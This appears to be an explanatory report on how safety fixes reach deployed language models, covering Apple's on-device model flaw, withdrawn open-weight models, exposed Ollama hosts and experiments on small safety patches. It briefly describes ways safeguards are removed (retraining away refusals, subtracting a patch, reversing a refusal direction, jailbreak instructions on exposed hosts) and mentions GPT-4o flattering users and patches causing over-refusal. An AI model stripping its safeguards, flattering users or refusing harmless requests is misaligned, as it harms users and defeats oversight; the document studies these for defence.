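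Android's upgrade figures show how slowly a fix would spread if Google also tied its model to major system versions. Google released Android 16 on 10 June 2025, and by early December it was on 7.5 percent of devices, according to Android Authority's *Android 16 is off to a strong start* (2026). Android 15 was on 19.3 percent, according to heise online's *New numbers on version distribution*, so nearly three-quarters of devices ran something older. By comparison, iOS 26 was on 66 percent of iPhones after five months. One reason for the gap is that phone makers release Android upgrades at different times. Google's Pixel phones got Android 16 first, Samsung began its upgrades in September, and other brands followed in late fall, according to NoypiGeeks.

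The phones that can run Gemini Nano are mostly expensive recent ones, which probably update sooner than the average Android device. Even so, a fix that required the latest major version of Android would not reach many of them. Google avoids this problem by delivering the model through AICore. The Android figures are therefore a good argument for updating the model separately from the operating system, but they don't measure how long Gemini Nano users wait for a fix.

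All these figures miss devices that stay offline, such as an iPad used in a clinic or workshop all year without a connection. Apple counts devices that make an App Store transaction on a particular day, and TelemetryDeck relies on data that apps send over the internet. For seldom-connected devices, *q* and *h* could both be much higher, but we can't estimate by how much from adoption statistics.

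### Severity ratings, stopgaps and older systems

Apple publishes a list of the security flaws that each update fixes. Neither Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) nor its *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.4* (2026) has an entry for the language model or a credit for RSAC. In the developer change log, Apple mentions improved guardrails in 26.4 but describes them as a way to block harmless content less often. A developer who read only the change log would not learn that the update also fixed a security flaw.

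Ordinary software flaws are much better documented. For example, macOS 26.4 fixed a flaw in the Phone app that could expose private data through log entries. That flaw has a public identifier, CVE-2026-28862, and its GCVE record lists a severity score of 5.3 (medium) and no known exploitation. A company deciding which of 10,000 laptops to update first can use such a record. Companies had nothing comparable for the model flaw until RSAC published its account.

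The usual scoring system may not suit language models well. An attack can succeed on 76 percent of attempts before a fix and 5 percent after it, and the flaw's severity depends on what each app lets the model do. Apple could still assign the flaw an identifier, list the affected versions, and publish the attack's success rate before and after the fix on the same set of prompts, without describing the attack.

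Users also had no good way to protect themselves during the 160 days. RSAC's only suggestion was to avoid apps that both use the local model and have access to sensitive data, and before April 2026 few people could have known to do this. Apple says it doesn't discuss security issues until it has investigated them and a patch is available. This policy keeps attackers from learning about unfixed flaws but leaves app developers unable to protect their users.

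Developers could have done quite a lot. Apple's own guide recommends loading prompts from a server when an app needs to change them quickly. An app could use the same kind of remote setting to stop passing text from strangers to the model, or to disconnect the model from health data. Apple could have advised developers to do this without revealing how the attack worked. Apple might also be able to send out new filters on their own, since macOS 27 runs them separately, though it has not announced a way to do this. (Small patches to the model itself are another possible shortcut.)

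Apple repairs older systems when it considers a flaw serious enough. It released iOS 18.7.7 on the same day as iOS 26.4, with many of the same ordinary fixes, and a week later offered that update to more devices to protect them from a web attack called DarkSword (Apple, *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7*, 2026). Apple made no such repair for the model, so owners of devices on 26.0 to 26.3 had to install all of 26.4 to get the hardened version.

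The same question will matter more now that iOS 27 is out. In early December 2026, 32.3 percent of the devices in TelemetryDeck's sample still ran iOS 26, which uses the previous-generation model. If someone reports a flaw in that model, Apple can either fix it in another iOS 26 update or tell people to move to iOS 27. An iOS 26 update would probably reach these people sooner, but Apple would have to develop and test a fix for a model it has already replaced.

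## Downloaded open-weight models: why withdrawal does not reach existing copies

The developer of an open-weight model can't send a repair to the people who have downloaded it, and usually doesn't know who they are. By contrast, an iPhone owner who puts off an update can still install Apple's repaired model later. Microsoft and Google have each withdrawn a model after publishing its weights, but existing copies kept working.

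### WizardLM-2: deleted within hours

A team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of chat models, on 15 April 2024. Microsoft deleted it from Hugging Face and GitHub within hours. The next day, the team apologized in a post, reproduced by Android Authority, saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how often a model produces insults, threats and similar text. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to an employee's account in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

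404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that several people had already downloaded the files and uploaded them again. This was probably allowed, because Microsoft had released them under the Apache 2.0 license, which irrevocably lets anyone copy and redistribute the work. One uploader on Hugging Face labeled the files as "taken down by microsoft". On 26 April, GitHub user ethanc8 (2024) listed several copies in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* and warned that they might not match the originals. The deletion had made that harder to check, because Microsoft's page was the obvious place to find the originals for comparison.

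People kept downloading WizardLM-2 for years after Microsoft deleted it. On Ollama, a program for running models locally, the download counter for *wizardlm2:7b* stood at 308,300 in January 2025 and had reached 615,400 by April 2026. About half of those downloads therefore happened at least nine months after the deletion. The counter doesn't measure how many people downloaded the model, since one person or automated system can download it many times. The smallest version takes up 4.1 GB, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. The largest has 141 billion weights and needs far more memory, but the copy on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page was still downloaded 9,808 times in a single month in mid-2026.

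The withdrawal did apparently keep one model from ever leaving Microsoft, a version with 70 billion weights that the company had already announced. Ollama's page still lists it as "coming soon".

WizardLM-2 was probably not very dangerous. OctoAI, a company that hosted the model on its servers, kept offering it after the deletion and had the testing company Vijil run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft had missed. Vijil used 9,900 provocative prompts in nine categories. WizardLM-2 passed 98.3 percent on average across the categories, compared with 89.5 percent for the Mistral base model on which Microsoft's team had built it. OctoAI gives an older Mistral chat model an overall score of 92.9, but that model's nine category scores average 98.5, so WizardLM-2 did about as well as a normal chat model. OctoAI had a commercial reason to publish a good result, and a toxicity test doesn't measure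 whether a model helps with crimes. Still, Microsoft seems to have been lucky, because it deleted the model before it knew the result and could not have recalled the downloaded copies if the result had been much worse.

### Gemma: removed from one website

Google's case began with a defamation complaint from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, she questioned a Google executive about false statements that Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, had generated about a conservative activist. In a letter the next day, Blackburn (2025) described a second example. When asked whether anyone had ever accused her of rape, Gemma had produced a false allegation of sexual misconduct and supported it with links to news articles, which led to error pages and unrelated stories. She demanded that Google shut the model down until the company could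 control it.

Google responded on Friday evening, 31 October, by removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) reprints TechCrunch's account of the decision. Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, and that it never intended Gemma as a consumer tool. Developers could still use the model on Google's servers through its programming interface, as *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (Android Authority, 2025) also notes.

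Google could have closed the programming interface that same evening but chose to leave it open. It could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded. Blackburn made this point in a second letter on 21 November. According to *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, and removing the model from AI Studio did nothing to stop them. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, didn't make up an allegation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google knew how to prevent the problem.

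One question is weak evidence about either model. Google can also add web search and filters to Gemini, while a developer who downloads Gemma has to build those. But Blackburn was right that the removal did not fix the underlying problem. In Google's defense, people who type a factual question into a website are probably more likely to believe the answer than developers who are testing a model, so ending access through the website may have prevented much of the harm.

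Google launched Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026) and offers its two larger models in AI Studio. By then, according to Google, developers had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants. If Gemma 4 makes up fewer allegations, people who use variants of older versions don't benefit until somebody rebuilds those variants on the new weights. Google could instead publish a small safety patch for the old weights, but users could decline it.

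### A scan of machines exposed to the internet

Download counts don't show which models people run. For *Silent Brothers*, security researchers at SentinelLABS, working with the internet-scanning company Censys, spent 293 days searching the internet for computers that run Ollama and answer requests from strangers. They found 175,108 of these hosts in 130 countries. A host can report which models it has installed, what those models support and sometimes the standing instructions its owner has given them.

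By default, Ollama accepts requests only from programs on the same computer unless the owner changes a setting. The scan therefore missed everyone who kept the default, which probably includes most people who run a private chatbot on a laptop. It also missed every machine that was offline and every user of other software, so nobody can work out the total number of user-held copies from the scan. Even within the sample, 36 percent of hosts appeared only once, while 13 percent, about 23,000 machines, produced nearly 76 percent of all observations.

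Over 48 percent of hosts reported support for tool calling, which lets a model request that other software search files, run code or send a message. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk when the host also lets strangers in without a password. The figure may overstate the danger somewhat, because another program has to carry out the model's requests, and many of these hosts may have no tools for the model to use.

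SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, using standard instructions that tell the model to ignore its safeguards. It could count only instructions that hosts revealed. The count would also miss hosts running a model that no longer refuses anything, because such a model doesn't need these instructions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have retrained and shared thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

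The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, in that order, however SentinelLABS weighted the data. Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 were already available by mid-2025, but the family names are poor evidence that most owners never update. Ollama labels the small WizardLM-2 model "llama" because of its architecture, although Microsoft didn't build it from Meta's Llama. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek retrained Llama and Qwen models on the output of its R1 model, and a scan that goes by architecture would list the retrained models under the old family names. A host with an old model may also have a newer one that its owner prefers, since the average host had four models installed by the end of the scan.

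A model's age doesn't show whether its safety behavior is outdated. An old model may have no known flaw that its successor fixes, and someone can strip the safeguards from a new model on the day it comes out. The stable ranking suggests that owners are slow to abandon old model families, but it doesn't measure how many owners run a model with a known flaw that a successor fixes.

A better measure seems feasible. Ollama gives every model file an identifier based on its contents, so researchers could collect these identifiers from exposed hosts and count how many belong to files that the developer has replaced or withdrawn. The count would miss machines that are not exposed, but it would give the first real estimate of how often owners of downloaded models switch to a corrected version.

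### The case that release is irreversible

Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI to show what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

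Casper and colleagues write that it is also hard to find out how far an open-weight model has spread and how people use it, let alone whether its benefits outweigh its harms. They cite one well-documented example of serious harm, though it involves image models rather than language models. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

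The evidence of harm from language models that run locally is weaker. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reviews the research and argues that most AI regulation assumes models run in large data centers where authorities can find them. Regulators cannot see a model on a personal computer. Sokhansanj describes possible harms in propaganda, hacking and biology, but acknowledges that research on misuse has focused on hosted models and that the risks of local ones are largely extrapolated. In the review's best real-world example, a Russian-backed propaganda outlet increased its daily output 2.4-fold with GPT-3, which OpenAI hosted.

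The lack of documented cases should lower our estimate of the harm from local models somewhat, but much less than it would for a hosted service, where the provider can monitor use. Even if people misused local models on a large scale, few of them would leave a trace that researchers could find. Some harms would still be visible wherever the model ran. Victims would receive a wave of unusually good phishing messages either way, and investigators sometimes recover the attackers' computers.

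Sokhansanj also takes the benefits of local models seriously. Researchers have used them to remove patients' names from radiology reports, and lawyers can use them without sending privileged material to another company. They can also help people with political work that a hosted service would refuse or record. These uses depend on the same lack of outside observation that worries regulators.

### The American debate of 2026

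In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. US officials were already unhappy about Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary had raised the possibility of sanctions, and that a White House official accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model by training on its answers.

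The technology industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter started with roughly 25 signers, according to Fortune (2026), and eventually had more than 230. They include Google and OpenAI, which had each withdrawn a model, and Hugging Face and Ollama, which distribute copies.

The signers accept that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that relying on a few hosted models is worse, because customers can become locked into a single provider and a failure at one company affects all of its customers at once. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 six weeks earlier was a good example of this. Open weights also let smaller companies compete without first paying to train a large model.

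The signers' safety argument is that when many outsiders can examine a model, they find flaws its developer missed and build safeguards for it. WizardLM-2 gives this argument some support, since OctoAI and Vijil could run Microsoft's missing test only because they had the weights. The comparison with open-source software, which the signers rely on heavily, works less well for repairs. A programmer who finds a bug in an open-source program can often fix it by changing a few lines, and established channels then deliver the fix to millions of computers. Someone who finds a flaw in a language model has to retrain it or add a filter, and most owners of existing copies will never hear about the result. Scrutiny does help owners who want a safer model and keep up with the news.

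Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply. According to Anthropic, Amodei opposes a ban, regards open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, and agrees with the letter about competition and customers' control. He disagrees with it about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly make a virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Because nobody can withdraw open weights after release, he wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

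Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, suspect such rules would protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Anthropic sells access to hosted models and would gain from restrictions on free ones. Many of the letter's signers also have money at stake, because they sell the chips, servers and software that open models run on.

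Simon Hedlin agrees with Amodei that a developer can't recall a downloaded model, but draws a different conclusion. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), Hedlin argues that if American companies stop releasing open models, people elsewhere will download Chinese ones with weaker safeguards. Hedlin therefore proposes that the US government promise to pay developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The payments would give developers a reason to invest in safeguards that survive release, but the proposal assumes that somebody knows how to build them.

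Much of this debate is about models too big for a phone or laptop. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, but most of those open-weight models need specialized hardware. For the small models that run on personal devices today, the defenders of open weights probably have the better argument. Even Amodei supports releasing models without dangerous capabilities, and he speaks well of industry proposals to exempt less capable models from testing. But small models keep improving. At some point, one that fits on a laptop will have the capabilities that worry Amodei in large models, and its publisher won't be able to withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

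### Hubs, hosts and runtime software

Other parties may be able to reach copies that the developer can't. Most people get models from a few sites and run them with a few programs, and some run them on rented servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) urges policymakers to recognize that firms that provide access to models are often best positioned to act.

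Companies that host models on their servers have the most control, since they can switch a model off. The Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. That could affect large models such as Kimi K3, which most people can use only through a hosting company, but it wouldn't affect a 4 GB model file on a laptop. In SentinelLABS's scan, about a third of hosts were with the largest cloud companies and another third were on home and telecom networks. The researchers couldn't identify the type of network for almost a fifth of hosts. A cloud company can shut down an exposed machine that someone is abusing, but often nobody has the authority to do this for a machine in a home.

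Hubs, the sites that distribute weights, can't reach existing copies but could prevent many new downloads. If Ollama had removed WizardLM-2 from its library in January 2025, it would have stopped about 300,000 later downloads from that site. Some of the people who downloaded it would have found it elsewhere, but others had probably never heard of the withdrawal and would have picked another model from the list.

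A hub that wants to enforce a withdrawal has to recognize the model, which is easy only for exact copies. Quantizing or retraining a model changes the file and therefore its identifier. Ollama's 4-bit and 5-bit versions of the small WizardLM-2 model, for instance, have completely different identifiers although they come from the same weights. Hubs could ask uploaders to name the model they started from, as many already do, but somebody who wants to evade a removal would lie.

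Runtime software, such as Ollama or llama.cpp, is the only one of these control points still present when a downloaded model runs. Its makers could include a list of withdrawn models in each update. When the owner starts a model on the list, the program would explain why the developer withdrew it and suggest a replacement. The program can check the list on the device, so nobody else needs to learn which models the owner runs. For WizardLM-2, the message could say that Microsoft removed the model before finishing toxicity testing.

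Such a warning would not stop an attacker. The code of these programs is public, so anyone can remove the check or keep using an old version. A program that refused to run listed models would be no harder to get around, and it would give whoever controls the list, or a government that pressures them, the power to disable software on other people's computers. Owners value local models partly because no one has that power. A warning would inconvenience them little and help the many people who have an outdated model only because nobody told them. It is roughly like a recall notice for a faulty toaster, and laws that let an authority order a recall would still depend on such a notice for copies in private hands.

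The software's defaults probably matter even more than warnings. SentinelLABS could find 175,108 hosts because their owners had changed one setting, while strangers could not reach the much larger group that left it alone. Runtime developers could also choose defaults for safety, for example by installing a small filter with each chat model and letting the owner turn it off. A parent who sets up a local chatbot for a child would probably leave the filter on, though people with bad intentions would turn it off immediately.

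### Filtering the training data before release

None of these measures constrains a person who has the weights and wants to misuse them. The only protection against such a person is whatever the developer built into the weights before release. Safety training alone offers little protection, because retraining can remove the refusals without removing the knowledge the model was trained to withhold.

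Before training a model, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it by filtering the training data to remove documents on subjects such as biological weapons. If someone later strips out the model's refusals, it will still lack the knowledge needed to answer requests on those subjects. To restore that knowledge, an attacker needs suitable documents and enough further training, which is much harder than removing the refusals.

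O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). According to a summary by Casper and colleagues, filtering training documents substantially reduced the model's knowledge of topics related to biological risk and used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien is the second author of the summary, so it isn't an independent assessment. Casper and colleagues conclude from this and similar research that filtered models can resist attempts to teach them harmful behavior from a small number of examples.

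Filtering should be manageable for small models too, even though it takes a larger share of their compute. The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of weights. If a filter uses 1 percent as much compute as training one model, it uses about 10 percent as much as training a model a tenth the size on the same text. But a developer who makes several sizes needs to filter the text only once.

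Wallace and colleagues (2025), however, found that one version of training data filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think the details of the method may explain the difference, but this is hard to check because developers rarely publish how much data they removed. The research so far suggests that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It doesn't seem to give lasting protection when the target is a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency, such as using toxic language or answering harmful requests.

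Hacking is particularly hard to filter because the same knowledge helps people attack systems and defend them. A model that knows nothing about software vulnerabilities would be a poor programming assistant. A model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from the harmless documents that remain. Developers may discover such failures only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

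Tools weaken the protection further. A filtered model that can search the web may find the documents its developer removed from the training data and summarize them for the user, though it would probably use them less skillfully than a model trained on the subject. Filtering therefore protects most when the device is truly offline, or when the missing knowledge is hard to find and takes expertise to apply.

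Neither WizardLM-2 nor Gemma would have been much safer with filtered data. Microsoft was worried about toxic language from WizardLM-2, and filtering doesn't durably remove that tendency. Gemma filled a gap in its knowledge with a plausible but false allegation. Google had no source story to delete from the training data, and removing other documents could create more gaps. Developers also can't filter for a danger that people discover only after training.

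Developers are looking for other ways to build protection into the weights. Amodei calls recent research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio promising. Casper and colleagues call for training methods that make a model harder to retrain for harmful purposes, but expect that someone with enough data and computing power can undo any safeguard. A realistic goal is to increase the data and computing power needed so that few people manage it.

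They also recommend staged release, in which the developer first offers the model only through its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later. Until then, the developer can still fix the model for everyone or decide not to publish the weights. Google might have learned during such a period that people were using Gemma to look up facts about real people. Even a short wait would have been enough for WizardLM-2, because OctoAI had the results of the missing test in the same week Microsoft released the model.

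## Small safety patches for deployed models: what the experiments show

A provider that finds a flaw after release can sometimes ship a safety patch, a small addition meant to correct the model's safety behavior, instead of a whole new model. In recent experiments, some patches made models refuse nearly every harmful request they had previously answered. But patches also undid earlier fixes and made models refuse harmless requests, so a provider has to test each one thoroughly.

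### Four ways to change a deployed model

A provider can replace the weights, add an adapter, add a learned prefix, or update only the filter. Replacing the weights can change any behavior but requires the largest download and the most testing. An adapter, such as the LoRA adapters that Chrome downloads, changes the calculations inside the model's layers.

A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. A learned prefix is a series of extra embeddings that the software puts in front of every prompt. It works somewhat like a hidden instruction, but training chooses the numbers directly, so they don't have to match any real words.

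The table gives rough figures for a model that takes up 4 GB, with a connection of 20 megabits per second.

| Change | Download | Time | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | 4 GB | 27 minutes | Restore the old file or download it again |
| Adapter | Under 1 MB to over 300 MB | Under 1 second to about 2 minutes | Unload the adapter |
| Learned prefix | 0.24 to 5 MB | 2 seconds or less | Stop adding the prefix |
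| New filter (300 million weights at 4 bits) | 150 MB | 1 minute | Restore the old filter |

If a patch is easy to remove, a provider that discovers a fault in its own patch can withdraw it, and an owner who controls the software can remove a patch they don't want.

### A prefix that imitates a safer model

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested a learned prefix they call a policy patch. They assume the provider has access to a safer model, the reference model, but can't easily send it to everyone. The reference can be a newer version, a hosted model or a model from another family, because training uses only its written answers.

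Training has two stages, which both adjust the prefix and leave the old model's weights unchanged. The first stage makes the old model likely to give the same answers as the reference model to a set of prompts. The second uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the reference model and an unsafe one from the old model, and makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. The first stage alone left the model fluent but almost as toxic as before. The second stage alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

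The standard prefix has 50 embeddings. In Llama-2-7B, an older model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so the prefix has 204,800, or about 0.003 percent of the model's 6.7 billion weights. The same share of a 4-billion-weight model is 120,000 numbers, or 240 kB at 16 bits each. The patch file for Llama-2-7B is 4.71 MB, over ten times what its numbers need at 16 bits, but it would still download in about two seconds.

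The patch's small size would help most with models that are rarely online. Over a poor connection of 100 kilobits per second, a 240 kB patch takes about 20 seconds to download, while a 4 GB model takes almost four days.

Arif and colleagues tested toxicity with prompts known to provoke toxic text, counting a prompt as a failure if at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The patch cut Llama-2-7B's failure rate from 99.2 to 12.5 percent, well below the reference model's 46.7 percent. Llama-3-8B improved less, from 98.3 to 45.8 percent. A written instruction to generate safe responses was much less effective than the patch's learned numbers, lowering Llama-2-7B's failure rate only to 83.1 percent.

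The results for refusals look even better. Arif and colleagues took three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, stored at 4 bits, and trained them to follow instructions without regard to safety. These models gave unsafe answers to 68 to 70 percent of 320 harmful requests without the patch and to none with it. Three jailbreak methods that always worked on the unpatched models failed every time on the patched ones.

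These perfect scores deserve some suspicion. The paper also reports perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For each of the three models, the patched version and the reference model have the same perplexity to four decimal places. This is very unlikely unless both gave the same stock refusals or the table contains an error. The paper reports no test of this patch on harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have passed.

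The experiments did test how the toxicity patch affected general knowledge. The two Llama models' scores fell by less than one percentage point, but the score of Aya-23, a multilingual model, fell from 49.4 to 44.0 percent. Aya-23's score on computer security questions fell from 66 to 52 percent.

Arif and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter on the same data. It had about 200 times as many numbers as the prefix and reduced toxicity slightly more, by 73 percent instead of 69. However, it slowed the model by 24 percent, while the prefix slowed it by 2.5 percent. On a phone, where speed and battery life matter, the prefix seems like the better choice for a quick repair. (A provider can avoid most of an adapter's slowdown by adding its numbers to the weights once, though this can cause trouble with quantized models.)

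### One patch for many versions of a model

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. Google, for example, could hardly train a separate patch for each of the many Gemma variants. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained one patch per base model and added it to different fine-tuned versions:

θ_deploy = θ_ft + φ*

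Here θ_ft is the weights of the base model after fine-tuning. The patch, φ*, is a LoRA adapter, and the star means it has been trained. Adding φ* to θ_ft weight by weight gives θ_deploy, the weights of the model that answers users.

An adapter trained for one set of weights may fail on another. TRACE deals with this by training the patch on a model that keeps changing. Each round has two steps:

1. With the patch switched off, training updates the base model on harmful answers and ordinary tasks, so its refusals get weaker.
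2. With the base model frozen and the patch switched on, training updates the patch to restore refusals while preserving ordinary answers.

The patch thus has to work at many stages of damage. In one comparison, the full method produced safe answers to 100 percent of harmful requests. A patch trained only on the undamaged base model did so for 16 percent, and one trained only on the final damaged model did so for 9 percent, about the same as no patch.

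Li and colleagues tested two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, after fine-tuning each on three harmful datasets. Without a defense, the models answered safely 2 to 18 percent of the time. With the patch, they answered safely 100 percent of the time in all six cases. When the fine-tuning data mixed harmful examples with a useful task, the patched models answered safely 94 to 100 percent of the time, and accuracy on the task changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Training the patch took about 21 minutes on powerful hardware, and adding it to a model took 0.41 seconds.

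A stricter evaluation of the Llama model put refusals at 94 to 100 percent, which is still very good. But the patch was trained on clearly harmful requests, all paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and Li and colleagues leave ambiguous requests to future research. For example, a parent who asks how many painkillers are dangerous for a toddler needs an answer, and we don't know whether the patched model would give one.

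TRACE is also designed for a hosted service, where customers upload training data but never receive the weights or the patch. On a user's own machine, anyone with both could subtract the patch from the deployed weights (θ_deploy − φ*) and recover the unpatched model. The patch is also much bigger than a prefix. It has about 168 million numbers, or 336 MB at 16 bits, calculated from Llama's dimensions and the adapter settings.

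### A patch that needs no training

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, made a patch with simple arithmetic. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Earlier research found that refusals depend heavily on one or a few directions in the space of possible activations. Han and Takahashi run harmful and harmless prompts through a base model, average the activations for each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. After scaling the result to length 1, they have a direction *v*. For each weight matrix *W* that they patch, they add

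Δ*W* = λ *v*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

When the patched matrix multiplies an input *x*, the output is *Wx* + λ *v*(*v*ᵀ*Wx*). Here *v*ᵀ*Wx* is the component of the original output in the direction *v*. The patch increases this component by a fraction λ, which is 20 percent at the small-model setting of λ = 0.2, and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. This is only approximately true for a fine-tuned model, because its *W* has changed.

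Finding the direction for a small model takes one to two minutes on a single graphics processor. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the patch has about 230,000 numbers and takes up less than half a megabyte.

Han and Takahashi tested their patches on 12 small public models from two families and on eight larger models. They used 15 benchmarks, which they combined into four scores and an overall average. The table shows the average change from the patch in percentage points. Higher is always better, so a negative number under "harmless requests" means more unnecessary refusals.

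| Base model | Harmful requests | Cyberattacks | Harmless requests | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

In all four families, the patched models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Three of the eight patched models in the Llama-3.2-1B group got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points, which the averages don't show. For one of these models, using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts when computing the direction turned a 1.8-point loss into a 0.5-point gain. A provider might therefore be able to repair a bad patch quite easily, but only if it tests the patch on that particular model.

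Even the gains are uncertain. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal, and all three agreed on only 22 percent of items. If a single judge had scored the answers, the small models' improvement on harmful requests could have been a decline. I would not want a provider to ship a patch based on a two-point gain measured this way.

Applying the patch with a negative λ weakens refusals instead of strengthening them, so Han and Takahashi plan to release their patches in stages, after reviewing the risk of misuse. But anyone who has the weights can calculate a similar direction in minutes, so publishing a patch for an open-weight model probably gives attackers little they couldn't already get.

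### How a fix can undo earlier fixes

A model uses the same weights for many behaviors, so training that improves one can damage another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it also happens with small patches.

Arif and colleagues trained patches for several problems in turn on Llama-2-7B. The toxicity patch alone cut the failure rate from 100 to 43 percent. The main test had reached 12.5 percent with the same model, so results seem to depend a good deal on the details of training. Training the same prefix further to reduce gender bias raised toxicity failures to 58 percent, even though half the training examples were about toxicity. In a version with a third round of training, on refusing harmful requests, toxicity failures reached 85 percent.

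Other ways of combining patches did worse. When each new problem got its own prefix and the earlier ones stayed fixed, toxicity failures rose to 93 percent. Averaging three separately trained prefixes left failures at 99 percent, and the model answered only 8 percent of harmful requests safely, compared with 10 percent without any patch. These results don't support the description of the patches as "composable" in the paper's abstract. A provider would probably do better to train one new patch on all known flaws together.

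A safety patch can appear to succeed while damaging the model. The gender bias patch made the model's writing extremely repetitive, even though it seemed to eliminate toxic text completely. When Li and colleagues left ordinary tasks out of TRACE's training, the patched model also repeated the same tokens over and over, and it scored 24.7 percent on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25 percent.

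A provider therefore needs to run every new patch through a full, permanent set of tests covering every flaw it has fixed, ordinary tasks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training a patch takes minutes or hours, so testing will often take up more of the exposure window than training.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Tests find only the failures someone thought to look for. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to guarantee in advance that an update won't break a chosen behavior. The provider picks a measurable requirement that the current model already meets, such as 90 percent accuracy at recognizing hate speech. An algorithm then looks for a range around each weight such that the model meets the requirement with any combination of weights within those ranges. If a later update pushes a weight out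 of its range, the software moves it back to the nearest limit. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

The algorithm can't try every combination, so it calculates limits on each layer's output. For example, if a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its input is 2, their product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The next layer starts from those limits and produces wider ones. In a deep network, the limits soon become too wide to be useful unless the early layers stay almost frozen.

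The guarantee is also statistical. It concerns average performance on one kind of input, which the provider has to estimate from a random sample. For a score between 0 and 1, *n* examples and a permitted error probability β, the safety margin is

√(ln(1/β) / (2*n*)).

With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the provider needs a worst case of at least 93.9 percent on the sample to guarantee 90 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence. But attackers don't send random samples, and a model that meets the 90 percent average can still fail on every prompt that uses a new jailbreak.

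In their language experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze models that turn text into embeddings and certified only a single layer on top, which classifies hate speech or sentiment. They obtained useful guarantees, but they did not certify the refusals of a model that generates text.

### Updating only the filter

This kind of guarantee may suit filters better than chat models, because a filter is a classifier too. A provider could freeze most of a filter and update the last layer to catch a new scam, with a guarantee that the filter would still recognize hate speech about as well as before.

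Updating only the filter can't make the main model worse at summarizing or weaken its own refusals. The provider can also test the new filter separately on a fixed set of labeled texts and use the same filter with several main models.

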